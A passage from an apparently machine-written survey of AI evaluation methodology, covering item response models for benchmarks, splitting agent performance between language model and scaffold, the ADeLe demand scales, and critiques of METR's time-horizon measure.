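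Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared all four methods. They simulated response matrices under three item response models, across 18,000 conditions, using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Because the true values in a simulation are known, the error in each estimate can be measured. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale could produce unreliable item parameters, and even unreliable rankings, when there were few systems or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

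Bulut cites a finding that 30 test-takers are not enough to recover item parameters well. Larger samples may also be too small, because the number needed depends on the distribution of abilities and the fitting method. By this standard, a good deal of published work has too few test-takers. Jo and Wilson's example in the first section used seven language models, and PSN-IRT's data had twelve. Jiang and colleagues recommend that evaluators simulate new data from their fitted model, fit the model again to those data and check whether it recovers the known values.

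### Probabilities in place of right and wrong

Another way to make up for a shortage of systems is to use more of the information in each answer. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question directly, it assigns a probability to every option. One model might give the correct option 95%, and another might give it 40%, with 20% for each of the other three. Both answers count as right, though the first is much stronger evidence of ability.

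Takayama and Shimizu put these probabilities into the two-parameter model as fractional responses, alongside ordinary 1s and 0s. This requires little new mathematics, because the equation for estimating ability in the previous section, Σa<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>j</sub> = Σa<sub>j</sub>P<sub>j</sub>(θ), still works if Y<sub>j</sub> is 0.95, provided that the fractions average to the chance of success that the model predicts. Fractions are also less noisy than 1s and 0s. A quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of P has a variance of at most P(1 − P), and it reaches that maximum only if every value is 0 or 1.

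In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 systems scored right or wrong. Adding 50 systems scored with probabilities made the item parameters slightly more certain than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. When they instead started with 100 systems scored with probabilities and added some scored right or wrong, the errors in the item parameters rose at first, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong scores the same weight as the more precise probabilities. The size of these effects depends on the amount of noise in the probabilities, which the researchers had to choose.

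They then combined MMLU results for 6,544 entries from two public leaderboards, most of which reported probabilities rather than right and wrong answers. Twenty-two language models appeared on both leaderboards, and their estimated abilities were generally higher when based on right and wrong answers. Most of the difference arises because a model that always gives the correct option a probability of 60% scores 0.6 when graded on probabilities, but 1 when graded on its answers if it always chooses the likeliest option. The method relies on both formats having the same average, which they didn't here.

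Even with thousands of rows, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions ended up with a discrimination of zero, so they have no meaningful difficulty. The method also suits older systems better than current ones. A language model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability for the correct option that evaluators can read off, and many companies do not release such probabilities.

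### When systems answer different items

Item response models have a clearer advantage over plain averages when systems have taken different items. Suppose a system with ability 1 takes only items of difficulty 1, and a system with ability 0 takes only items of difficulty −1. Under the Rasch model, the first will average 50% and the second 73%, so the weaker system will have the higher average.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this problem in several invented settings. With complete data, ranking by average score gave the correct order. In the worst case, eight security products faced six kinds of attack, a third of the product-attack combinations were missing, and a weak product faced only easy attacks. The ranking by average score then had a correlation of 0.809 with the true ranking and put the third-best product first. A two-parameter model recovered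 the true order. Across 150 combinations of missing data and spread in difficulty, its ranking's correlation with the true one never fell below 0.993.

These figures make the method look better than it would on real data. Kang generated the data from a two-parameter model, so the tested model was certain to be correct. Each product also had 500 attempts at each kind of attack it faced, while most benchmarks record a single attempt. That is why eight products were enough here, although 30 systems are too few on an ordinary benchmark. Averaging can also mislead on real matrices with gaps, such as LiveCodeBench's.

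The correction also works only if the sets of items taken by different systems overlap. If one group of systems took only the first half of a benchmark and another group took only the second half, nobody could tell whether the second group did better because it was stronger or because its items were easier. Some systems have to take items from both halves so that the groups can be compared.

### Language model or scaffold?

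The same problem arises within each row of a matrix like SWE-bench Verified's, where people usually want to know how much the language model and the scaffold each contribute. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 items depending on which of nine scaffolds it was used with, a range of almost 30 percentage points. The scores of the top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points.

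Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, proposed that the two contributions simply add up. If μ is the ability of the language model and γ the ability of the scaffold, then

P = σ(μ + γ − b)

Few combinations of language model and scaffold appear on more than one leaderboard, but many individual language models and scaffolds do. Adding the language model's ability to the scaffold's can therefore link leaderboards that have almost no combinations in common. The sum also gives a prediction for combinations that nobody has run. Ge and colleagues tested such predictions on SWE-bench Verified. Given one success and one failure picked at random, their model gave the success the higher chance 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a baseline that used only how often other systems solved each item. They concluded that the abilities add up without any special effect of the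 combination, but warned that this may stop being true as companies train language models for particular scaffolds.

Liu and colleagues used much of the same data but reached a different conclusion. If abilities add up, a better scaffold should be better with every language model. They measured the gap between two scaffolds with one language model and again with another, and in six of nine comparisons the gap changed by too much to be chance. Agentless, a scaffold, beat one from the software company EPAM by about 12 points with GPT-4o, but the EPAM scaffold was slightly ahead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

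Neither result is conclusive. Most of the accuracy in predictions like those of Ge and colleagues comes from knowing which items are hard, as Bulut found with his own predictions, so they could be accurate overall even if some combinations did unusually well or badly. As for the reversals, EPAM's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an average of three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 items. If only the first had been used, Agentless would have led with both language models. But when Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the best submission for each combination, five of the nine differences remained significant after the strictest correction, so averaging does not explain all the reversals.

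Bulut's answer was to put the combination into the equation and measure it. He writes the ability of a system as

θ = μ + γ + δ

where δ is whatever the language model and the scaffold do not explain separately. The statistical model treats each of the three as a draw from its own bell curve, and the variances of the curves show how much each part contributes to the differences between systems. Ge and colleagues' version is the special case in which δ is always zero.

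He fitted this to 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and 143 to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal. He also fitted it to the connected core of each leaderboard, in which every language model appears with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two language models.

| Data | Submissions | Language model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
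| SWE-bench Verified, core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first line is the least reliable. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 language models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one language model. (34 submissions did not disclose their language model, and Bulut had to treat each as a new one.) When a language model and a scaffold appear only with each other, their results can't show how much of the system's ability comes from each. If such a system's ability is 2 units above average, the statistical model divides the 2 units in proportion to the variances it has estimated for the whole leaderboard. It assigns about 1.06 to the language model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair, which are the same 53%, 38% and 9% as before.

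A language model that appears in only one scaffold is less of a problem if that scaffold has run many other models. The mini-swe-agent scaffold accounts for 39 submissions, and comparing language models within it holds the scaffold fixed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a similar reference scaffold, Terminus 2. As a check, Bulut estimated the language models' abilities without any Terminus 2 results. For the 25 models he could compare, these estimates correlated at 0.95 with the abilities measured in Terminus 2.

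Much of the fall in the scaffolds' share of the variance, from 38% to 14%, comes from the language models in the SWE-bench core, which differ far more in ability than those on the whole leaderboard, with a variance of 5.11 against 1.66. The scaffolds' own variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the language models' variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffolds' share in the core would have been about 30%. A good scaffold, one standard deviation above average, would still raise the success rate on a middling item from 50% to about 72%. With ten language models and ten scaffolds, the shares are also very uncertain, and the scaffolds' share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

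Bulut finds support for both sides of the dispute. Dropping δ makes the fit clearly worse on both leaderboards, so abilities are not strictly additive, but the effect is small enough that their sum still predicts well. For new combinations whose parts both appeared in other combinations, his model's predictions of the success rate were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Averaging the same language model's other submissions did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points.

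A pair of language model and scaffold that performs one standard deviation better than expected would raise a 50% success rate to 64% in the SWE-bench core and 58% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That difference hardly matters when comparing systems from different years, but it could easily reorder the top thirty. Liu and colleagues also asked whether scaffolds keep their order when the language model changes. Bulut counted how often language models change order when the scaffold changes, and found only two reversals in 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. Language models differ more than scaffolds do, so their order is less likely to change.

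Besides how well a language model and a scaffold fit together, δ includes chance variation between runs and the effects of updates to a scaffold that keeps its name. It can also include errors in the data. One submission reported solving 69.6% of the items, but its published file marked every item as a failure. Leaving in that file and one other broken file would have raised the variance of δ from 0.29 to 1.67. Bulut found both by checking files against the totals that 41 submissions reported, but he couldn't check the other 127 this way because they reported no total.

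Even a perfect partition of these leaderboards would describe only the systems that teams chose to submit. Teams pick scaffolds to suit their language models and tune the two together, so the estimates don't measure how much a given system would gain from a new scaffold. To measure that, someone would have to run each language model in the same set of scaffolds, preferably several times per combination.

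## Abilities measured against the demands of tasks

Item response models estimate an item's difficulty from how a particular collection of systems did on it. Another approach is to rate how much of an ability each item demands, based on the item's content, and then find the demand level at which a given system starts to fail.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use the high jump as an analogy. We can't say much about an athlete's next attempt from her 85% success rate alone, because we don't know how high the bar was. But if we know that she clears two metres and fails above that, we can predict that she will fail at three.

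José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who co-authored most of the work described below, distinguished two kinds of evaluation in a 2017 article that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* cites. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does on a particular task or benchmark. Ability-oriented evaluation estimates a property of the system that should also explain its results on other tasks.

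### Measurement layouts

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned the idea into a statistical method. They specify how the demands of a task and the abilities of a system combine to produce success, and call this a measurement layout. In one example, they used the results of 68 agents on 69 simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which artificial agents look for a reward in a simulated 3D arena. The rewards differ in size, distance and position, and a small, distant reward behind the agent is clearly more demanding than a large one in front of it.

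The layout gives each agent two abilities, navigation and vision, measured in the same units as the demands. Navigation ability runs from 0 to 5.3, the range of the distances, and visual ability from 0 to 1.9, the range of the sizes. Two other parameters represent any preference for left or right and unexplained noise. The visual margin is the difference between visual ability and the demand of a small reward, and a logistic function converts it into a probability of success at the visual part of the task. The probability of success at navigation is calculated the same way, with corrections for the reward's position. Each part resembles the Rasch model, except that the difficulty comes from the task itself.

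Burden and colleagues calculate the chance of reaching the reward by multiplying the two chances and adjusting for noise. They multiply because good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. Adding or averaging the margins before applying the logistic function would be more natural if one ability could make up for the other. The choice matters a great deal for agents with uneven abilities. An agent 3 units above the navigation demand and 3 units below the visual demand would succeed about 4.5% of the time under multiplication, but 50% of the time under averaging.

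A single failure doesn't show which ability was lacking, so the method has to combine evidence from different tasks. Suppose an agent has either poor vision or poor navigation, with equal probability, and it fails to reach a small reward close by. If agents with poor vision fail this task 90% of the time and agents with poor navigation 20%, the odds of poor vision rise to 4.5 to 1. The agent then reaches a large reward far away, which agents with poor vision do 80% of the time and agents with poor navigation 10%, so the odds rise eightfold, to 36 to 1. Burden and colleagues apply this reasoning, called Bayesian inference, to abilities that vary continuously. They start with no strong assumption about the abilities' values and end with a range of plausible values for each.

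The agents' accuracies ran from 4% to 99%. The least accurate agents had both abilities close to zero and the most accurate had both at the maximum, but some agents in the middle were clearly better at one than at the other. An agent at the maximum might be able to do much more, since the tasks included no smaller or more distant rewards.

Each agent's profile depends only on its own results and the layout. But the method needs many varied tasks and someone who understands the domain well enough to write the layout. A wrong decision about whether abilities compensate for each other would distort every profile.

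### Eighteen scales for language models

A question about law or chemistry has no distance or size to measure. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote rubrics for rating the demands of such questions and applied them to existing benchmarks. The rated collection, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 demand scales and a separate measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

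| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
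| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality; volume |
| Not a demand | unguessability, from 0 to 100 |

Atypicality is meant to catch memorised answers, so it is high for items unlikely to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten easy sums scored as one item are harder to get entirely right than a single sum, but they require no better arithmetic, so the difference is counted under volume. A multiple-choice question with four options has an unguessability of 75.

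The demand scales run from 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or above", and the rubric gives three example items for each level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 on modelling other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. For knowledge, the levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. As a rule of thumb for all 18 scales, each additional level should make success about ten times rarer among people.

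Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 items from 20 benchmarks. They removed items with apparently wrong answers or unclear wording, and items on which two language models disagreed about the grading. This left 16,108 items from 63 tasks. GPT-4o then rated each item on each scale, giving 289,944 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three rating each item. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, the majority decided. Agreement was measured on an index that is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for random ones. It averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus.

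This index can be high even when raters disagree. By its usual formula, two raters who differed by one level on every item would still score 0.83 on a six-level scale. The index is also high when raters put nearly everything at level 2 or 3, even if they disagree about which items are harder. Prunty and colleagues used rank correlations instead. They wrote 18 rubrics of their own and had two models from different companies, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate almost 20,000 items. On 16 of the scales, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. They dropped the other two, one for attention and inhibitory control and one for remembering to do things later, because the correlations were at most 0.09.

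### From ratings to an ability of 4.3

Most items make several demands at once, so a system may fail a physics question for reasons other than a lack of physics knowledge. To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues use only items on which no other demand is rated higher. For natural-science knowledge at level 3, for example, they keep the items that rate 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other. They calculate the system's success rate on the items kept at each level and fit a logistic curve that falls as the demand rises. Following psychometric convention, they define the system's ability as the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

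Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 items selected for natural-science knowledge, and its estimated ability was 4.3. It should therefore succeed more often than not on items at level 4, much more often at level 2, and less than half the time at level 5. It may still fail some items below level 4.3.

Now suppose a tester repeats the 699 items at level 5 five hundred times. Accuracy drops below 40% because nearly all the items are now at level 5, but the ability stays at 4.3. The curve depends on the success rate at each level, which repeating items doesn't change. Ability would also stay the same in an item response model with known difficulties. ADeLe adds a source of difficulties that does not depend on how other systems performed. Its abilities are population-free in this sense, so a new generation of stronger systems would not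 change an old system's 4.3, though it could change abilities in a model fitted to all the systems' results.

However, repeating the same items is an easy test. A harder one is to add new level-5 items chosen because language models fail them. The success rate at level 5 will then fall, and so will the ability, unless the rubric gives those items a higher rating. The ability stays the same only if items with the same rating are about equally hard for the system. The collection also depends on other systems, because Zhou and colleagues admitted only benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's level scored below 75%.

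When fitting the curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that every system fails, and give it half of the total weight. Some strong language models have abilities above 5, the top of the scale, and those figures depend heavily on this assumption. In practice, they calculate ability as the area under the curve from level 0, which is close to the 50% point for strong systems but not for weak ones. For example, a system that succeeds half the time at level 0 and has a slope of 1 gets an ability of 0.69 rather than 0.

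Zhou and colleagues call these ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They say that doubling the level should halve the log-odds of success, the quantity inside the logistic function. Their fitted curves don't follow this rule. With an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, where halving would give 1.15. The curves show that an ability of 4 is higher than an ability of 2, but not that it is twice as high.

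### What the profiles show

The 15 language models tested had different strengths. Larger models generally had more knowledge, but the gains from size alone became small among the largest models in a family. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The result on modelling other minds is based on only about 300 items.

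The ratings also describe the benchmarks. A set of civil service examination questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time had items in such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good system from a better one. Averaging scores from benchmarks like these under the label "reasoning" mixes several abilities and levels of difficulty.

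### Predicting success on new tasks

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict success on items a system has not attempted. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict success from an item's 19 numbers. They compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question: a random forest that uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and a small Llama model trained for the purpose.

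The table shows how often each predictor gave a solved item a higher chance of success than a failed one. Guessing would score 0.50. The averages give more weight to the stronger language models.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

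On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted no better than the trained Llama model, but they needed only about four seconds of training for each language model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The ratings did better on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two methods.

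The advantage is real, but even the ratings lost considerable accuracy on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough to make such models fail. The shortage will be worse for the much stronger systems of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10, for items that reach the top of the present one.

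These results support the ratings more than they support the ability profiles. The random forest doesn't use the 4.3 or any other ability score. It learns from each language model's results how success varies with the 19 numbers, and it would work just as well if one of the scales were reversed. Six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set, so good prediction doesn't require 18 separate abilities.

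### Are the levels right for people?

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked the rule that each level makes success ten times rarer. They rated items with known human success rates from school and reasoning tests. Because the test-takers were not a representative sample of humanity, the researchers asked language models to estimate how the world's population would do.

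The factor was far from ten on most of the scales. It was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition (the three scales on thinking about one's own thinking) and 5.1 for knowledge. For comprehension and expression and for spatial reasoning it was close to 1, meaning that items at higher levels were hardly any harder for people. On the knowledge scales, success at level 5 is about 680 times rarer than at level 1, rather than the 10,000 times that a factor of ten would give. If these figures are right, level 4 on one scale isn't comparable with level 4 on another, and a profile that shows a system to be better at comprehension than at knowledge may compare unlike units.

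The figures are unreliable. Romero and colleagues tested the method by having language models predict the success rates of a full sample from those of one subgroup. The predictions were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so the models' adjustments made the ranking of items worse on that test. Extrapolating to the whole world is harder, and there are no true rates to check the results against.

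### Are they right for machines?

Even a perfect scale of human difficulty might not fit a language model. In the addition tests described earlier, GPT-5 did better when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three, but a person applying a rubric would have no reason to rate adding 50-digit numbers as more demanding than adding 51-digit ones. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, for which people rely on planning and practised skill while AI systems may rely more on matching patterns. They accept that ratings alone can't show whether the scale fits AI systems, and that researchers have to compare predictions with what systems do in use.

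Having a language model do the rating doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-4o applies a rubric written in terms of human thinking. Still, most of the ratings correlate with failure, and they help predict it on unfamiliar benchmarks. They evidently capture a good part of what makes items hard for machines, but they can miss difficulties specific to one system.

### What the dominance rule discards

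The natural-science curve uses fewer than a quarter of the items in ADeLe, none of them at level 0 or 1. It excludes items rated 3 on natural science and 4 on logic, although many real scientific problems are like this.

The items that remain aren't pure tests of one ability, because the rule allows ties. If half of the level-4 science items also demand logic at level 4, a system with excellent scientific knowledge but poor logic might fail all of those and solve all the others. Its success rate at level 4 would then be 50%, so its scientific ability would be estimated at about 4, however much science it knows. If fewer of the items demanded logic, the estimate would be higher. Although the estimate doesn't depend on other systems, it depends on which demands tend to occur together in the chosen benchmarks.

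Prunty and colleagues avoid discarding items by putting all the demands into one equation, as in a measurement layout. Demanding items tend to be demanding in several ways, so they first merged their 16 remaining scales into eight. For each of an item's K active demands, they take the margin m<sub>k</sub>, which is ability minus demand level, and combine the margins as

z = α − (1/τ) log[(e<sup>−τm<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>−τm<sub>K</sub></sup>) / K]

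The chance of success is σ(z). The parameter τ controls compensation, the extent to which strengths make up for weaknesses. When τ is close to zero, z is the average of the margins plus α, so a strength can fully offset a weakness. As τ grows, z depends increasingly on the smallest margin. With α = 0 and margins of 3 and −3, the chance of success is 50% when τ is close to zero, 9% when τ = 1 and about 5% when τ is very large.

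The value τ = 1 was chosen because it worked well in simulations with 20 artificial agents whose abilities were known. The simulations show that the method can recover abilities if the equation is correct, but not that real systems follow it.

The simulations also showed that one system's results cannot separate its overall level of ability from α, because raising all the abilities by 1 and lowering α by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. When each agent was fitted with its own α, the estimates recovered the agents' relative strengths and weaknesses well, but the estimated overall levels had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true ones. With a single α for all agents, the correlation rose to 0.98. However, the simulated agents did share one α, which may not be true of real systems. ADeLe's curves avoid this ambiguity because they define ability directly by the success rate.

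### Later work

*Nature* published the ADeLe study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Other researchers have used its scales for new purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small subsets of benchmark items, and *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses them to show that language models' abilities have risen almost linearly over time. The latter analysis covers only text, omits several model families, including Claude, and has no items above level 5. The linear trend also means little unless the levels are equally spaced, and the results of Romero and colleagues cast doubt on whether they are.

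The papers by Prunty et al. and Romero et al. extend or test parts of the method, but both share authors with the original study. A stronger check would be for a separate group to rate new items and publish its predictions before running the systems on them.

### Abilities and tendencies

More ability should never make success less likely. Tendencies are different, because a system can have too much of one. A system that never admits ignorance will invent answers to unanswerable questions, while one that is too cautious will decline questions it could have answered. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, from February 2026, calls such tendencies propensities. In place of a single difficulty, it gives each item a band of suitable values, from b<sub>l</sub> to b<sub>u</sub>:

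P = A σ(a(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)) σ(a(b<sub>u</sub> − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency. The first logistic function is low when the system has too little of it, and the second is low when it has too much, so the curve is shaped like a hill rather than an S. The factor A raises the curve's peak to 1, and adjusting a for narrow bands keeps the chance of success near 50% at the edges. If b<sub>u</sub> is infinite, no amount is too much, and the formula becomes the two-parameter model.

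For example, a system that prefers red to blue may have to choose the pot containing more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red may lead it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. The second item therefore has a wider band of acceptable bias, though an unbiased system would get both right.

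The researchers had a language model rate the bands. They used prompts to push twelve language models towards or away from four tendencies: preferring red, taking risks, being introverted and answering beyond their knowledge. In most cases the measured tendency closely followed the prompt, with exceptions such as Nemo, whose measured introversion barely changed.

They then added ratings for three of the tendencies to ADeLe's 18 demand ratings and predicted success on six ordinary benchmarks. The extra ratings made no clear difference on familiar benchmarks. On unfamiliar ones, they improved the prediction score by an average of 0.019 on the 0-to-1 measure in the table above, with gains for 10 of the 12 language models. The improvement may be small because exam-style questions give a system's tendencies little chance to affect the result. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in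 long tasks and in dealings with people, but have not yet tested this.

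## Human time as a measure of difficulty

A rating of level 4 for logical reasoning means little to someone who hasn't read the rubric. The time a task takes a skilled person is easier to understand, and testers can measure it with a clock. METR, a non-profit research organisation, uses human time as the difficulty scale for the time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress. The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for machines.

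### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and the other seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One of the 170 tasks, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes people nine minutes, and another, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes.

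Each system, a language model with its scaffold, attempts each task about eight times. A program scores the attempts, and any partial score becomes a success or a failure depending on whether it reaches a human standard. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each system's results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are estimated for each system. This resembles the two-parameter item response model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from timing people, not from the systems' results, and the slope β varies by system instead of by item. When t equals h, the system has a 50% chance of success, so h, its 50% time horizon, is an ability estimate in units of human time.

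Because the equation uses logarithms, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. A system with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 77% of half-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the systems complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

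### Timing people

The original study used over 800 timed attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. When a task had too few successful attempts, METR used an expert estimate instead. It did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in the larger suite it adopted in January 2026.

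The people being timed were new to the code. When METR tested contractors on fixes to its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a newcomer, which someone familiar with the code might do in 7 to 24 minutes.

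Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes the human times too short, because many of the people who failed would have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the systems' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

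The rate of growth is more certain, since an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor doesn't affect it. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true growth is faster than it looks.

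### The latest horizons

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best systems' horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, when GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. Horizons have grown faster since that estimate.

| Language model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
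| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for the two Claude models, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the one for GPT-6 Astra. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every four months between o3 and GPT-6 Astra. Faisal gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months.

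Long horizons are hard to measure. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, which is wide because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were only estimated. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon substantially. In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks that November in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

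### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's equation assumes that difficulty for machines rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend but in this case never falls:

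P = σ(a(θ − f(log t)))

All 26 systems share the slope a and the curve f, which converts human time into difficulty for machines. A system's 50% horizon is the human time t at which f(log t) equals the system's ability θ. In January 2026, METR suggested using a spline, but fitting a separate spline for each system predicted no better than straight lines, probably because one system's results contain too little information to determine a whole curve.

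Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller item response model, in which each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the curve. This model allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. In both versions, the curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for these systems a half-hour task was on average hardly more difficult than a two-minute one.

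A tenfold rise in the horizon can therefore correspond to different gains in ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of human time adds 0.1 units of difficulty inside the flat stretch and 1 unit outside it. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings, and so does raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The first rise, inside the flat stretch, needs 0.33 units of ability and the second, outside it, needs 3.3, but the two look the same on METR's chart. In Nguyen and Fithian's results, a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had similar success rates on tasks of every length.

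To check whether the bend improved predictions for tasks not used in fitting, they divided the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from a model fitted to the other four. Both of their models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of prediction quality. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the straight and curved models gave almost the same predictions. The correction therefore changes estimates of earlier AI progress more than recent ones. The flat stretch might also be specific to METR's tasks, and another collection could have one elsewhere or none.

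Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities from their fuller model without converting them back into time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on this suite better than it shows the task length each system completes half the time. Ability depends on a system's results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the chart's exponential growth, which does not depend on this distinction, but they see no reason why tasks longer than the present ones should continue the straight line.

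### Why success falls with length

Human time might predict failure simply because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a system has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a person would need. Its chance of success is then

P = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

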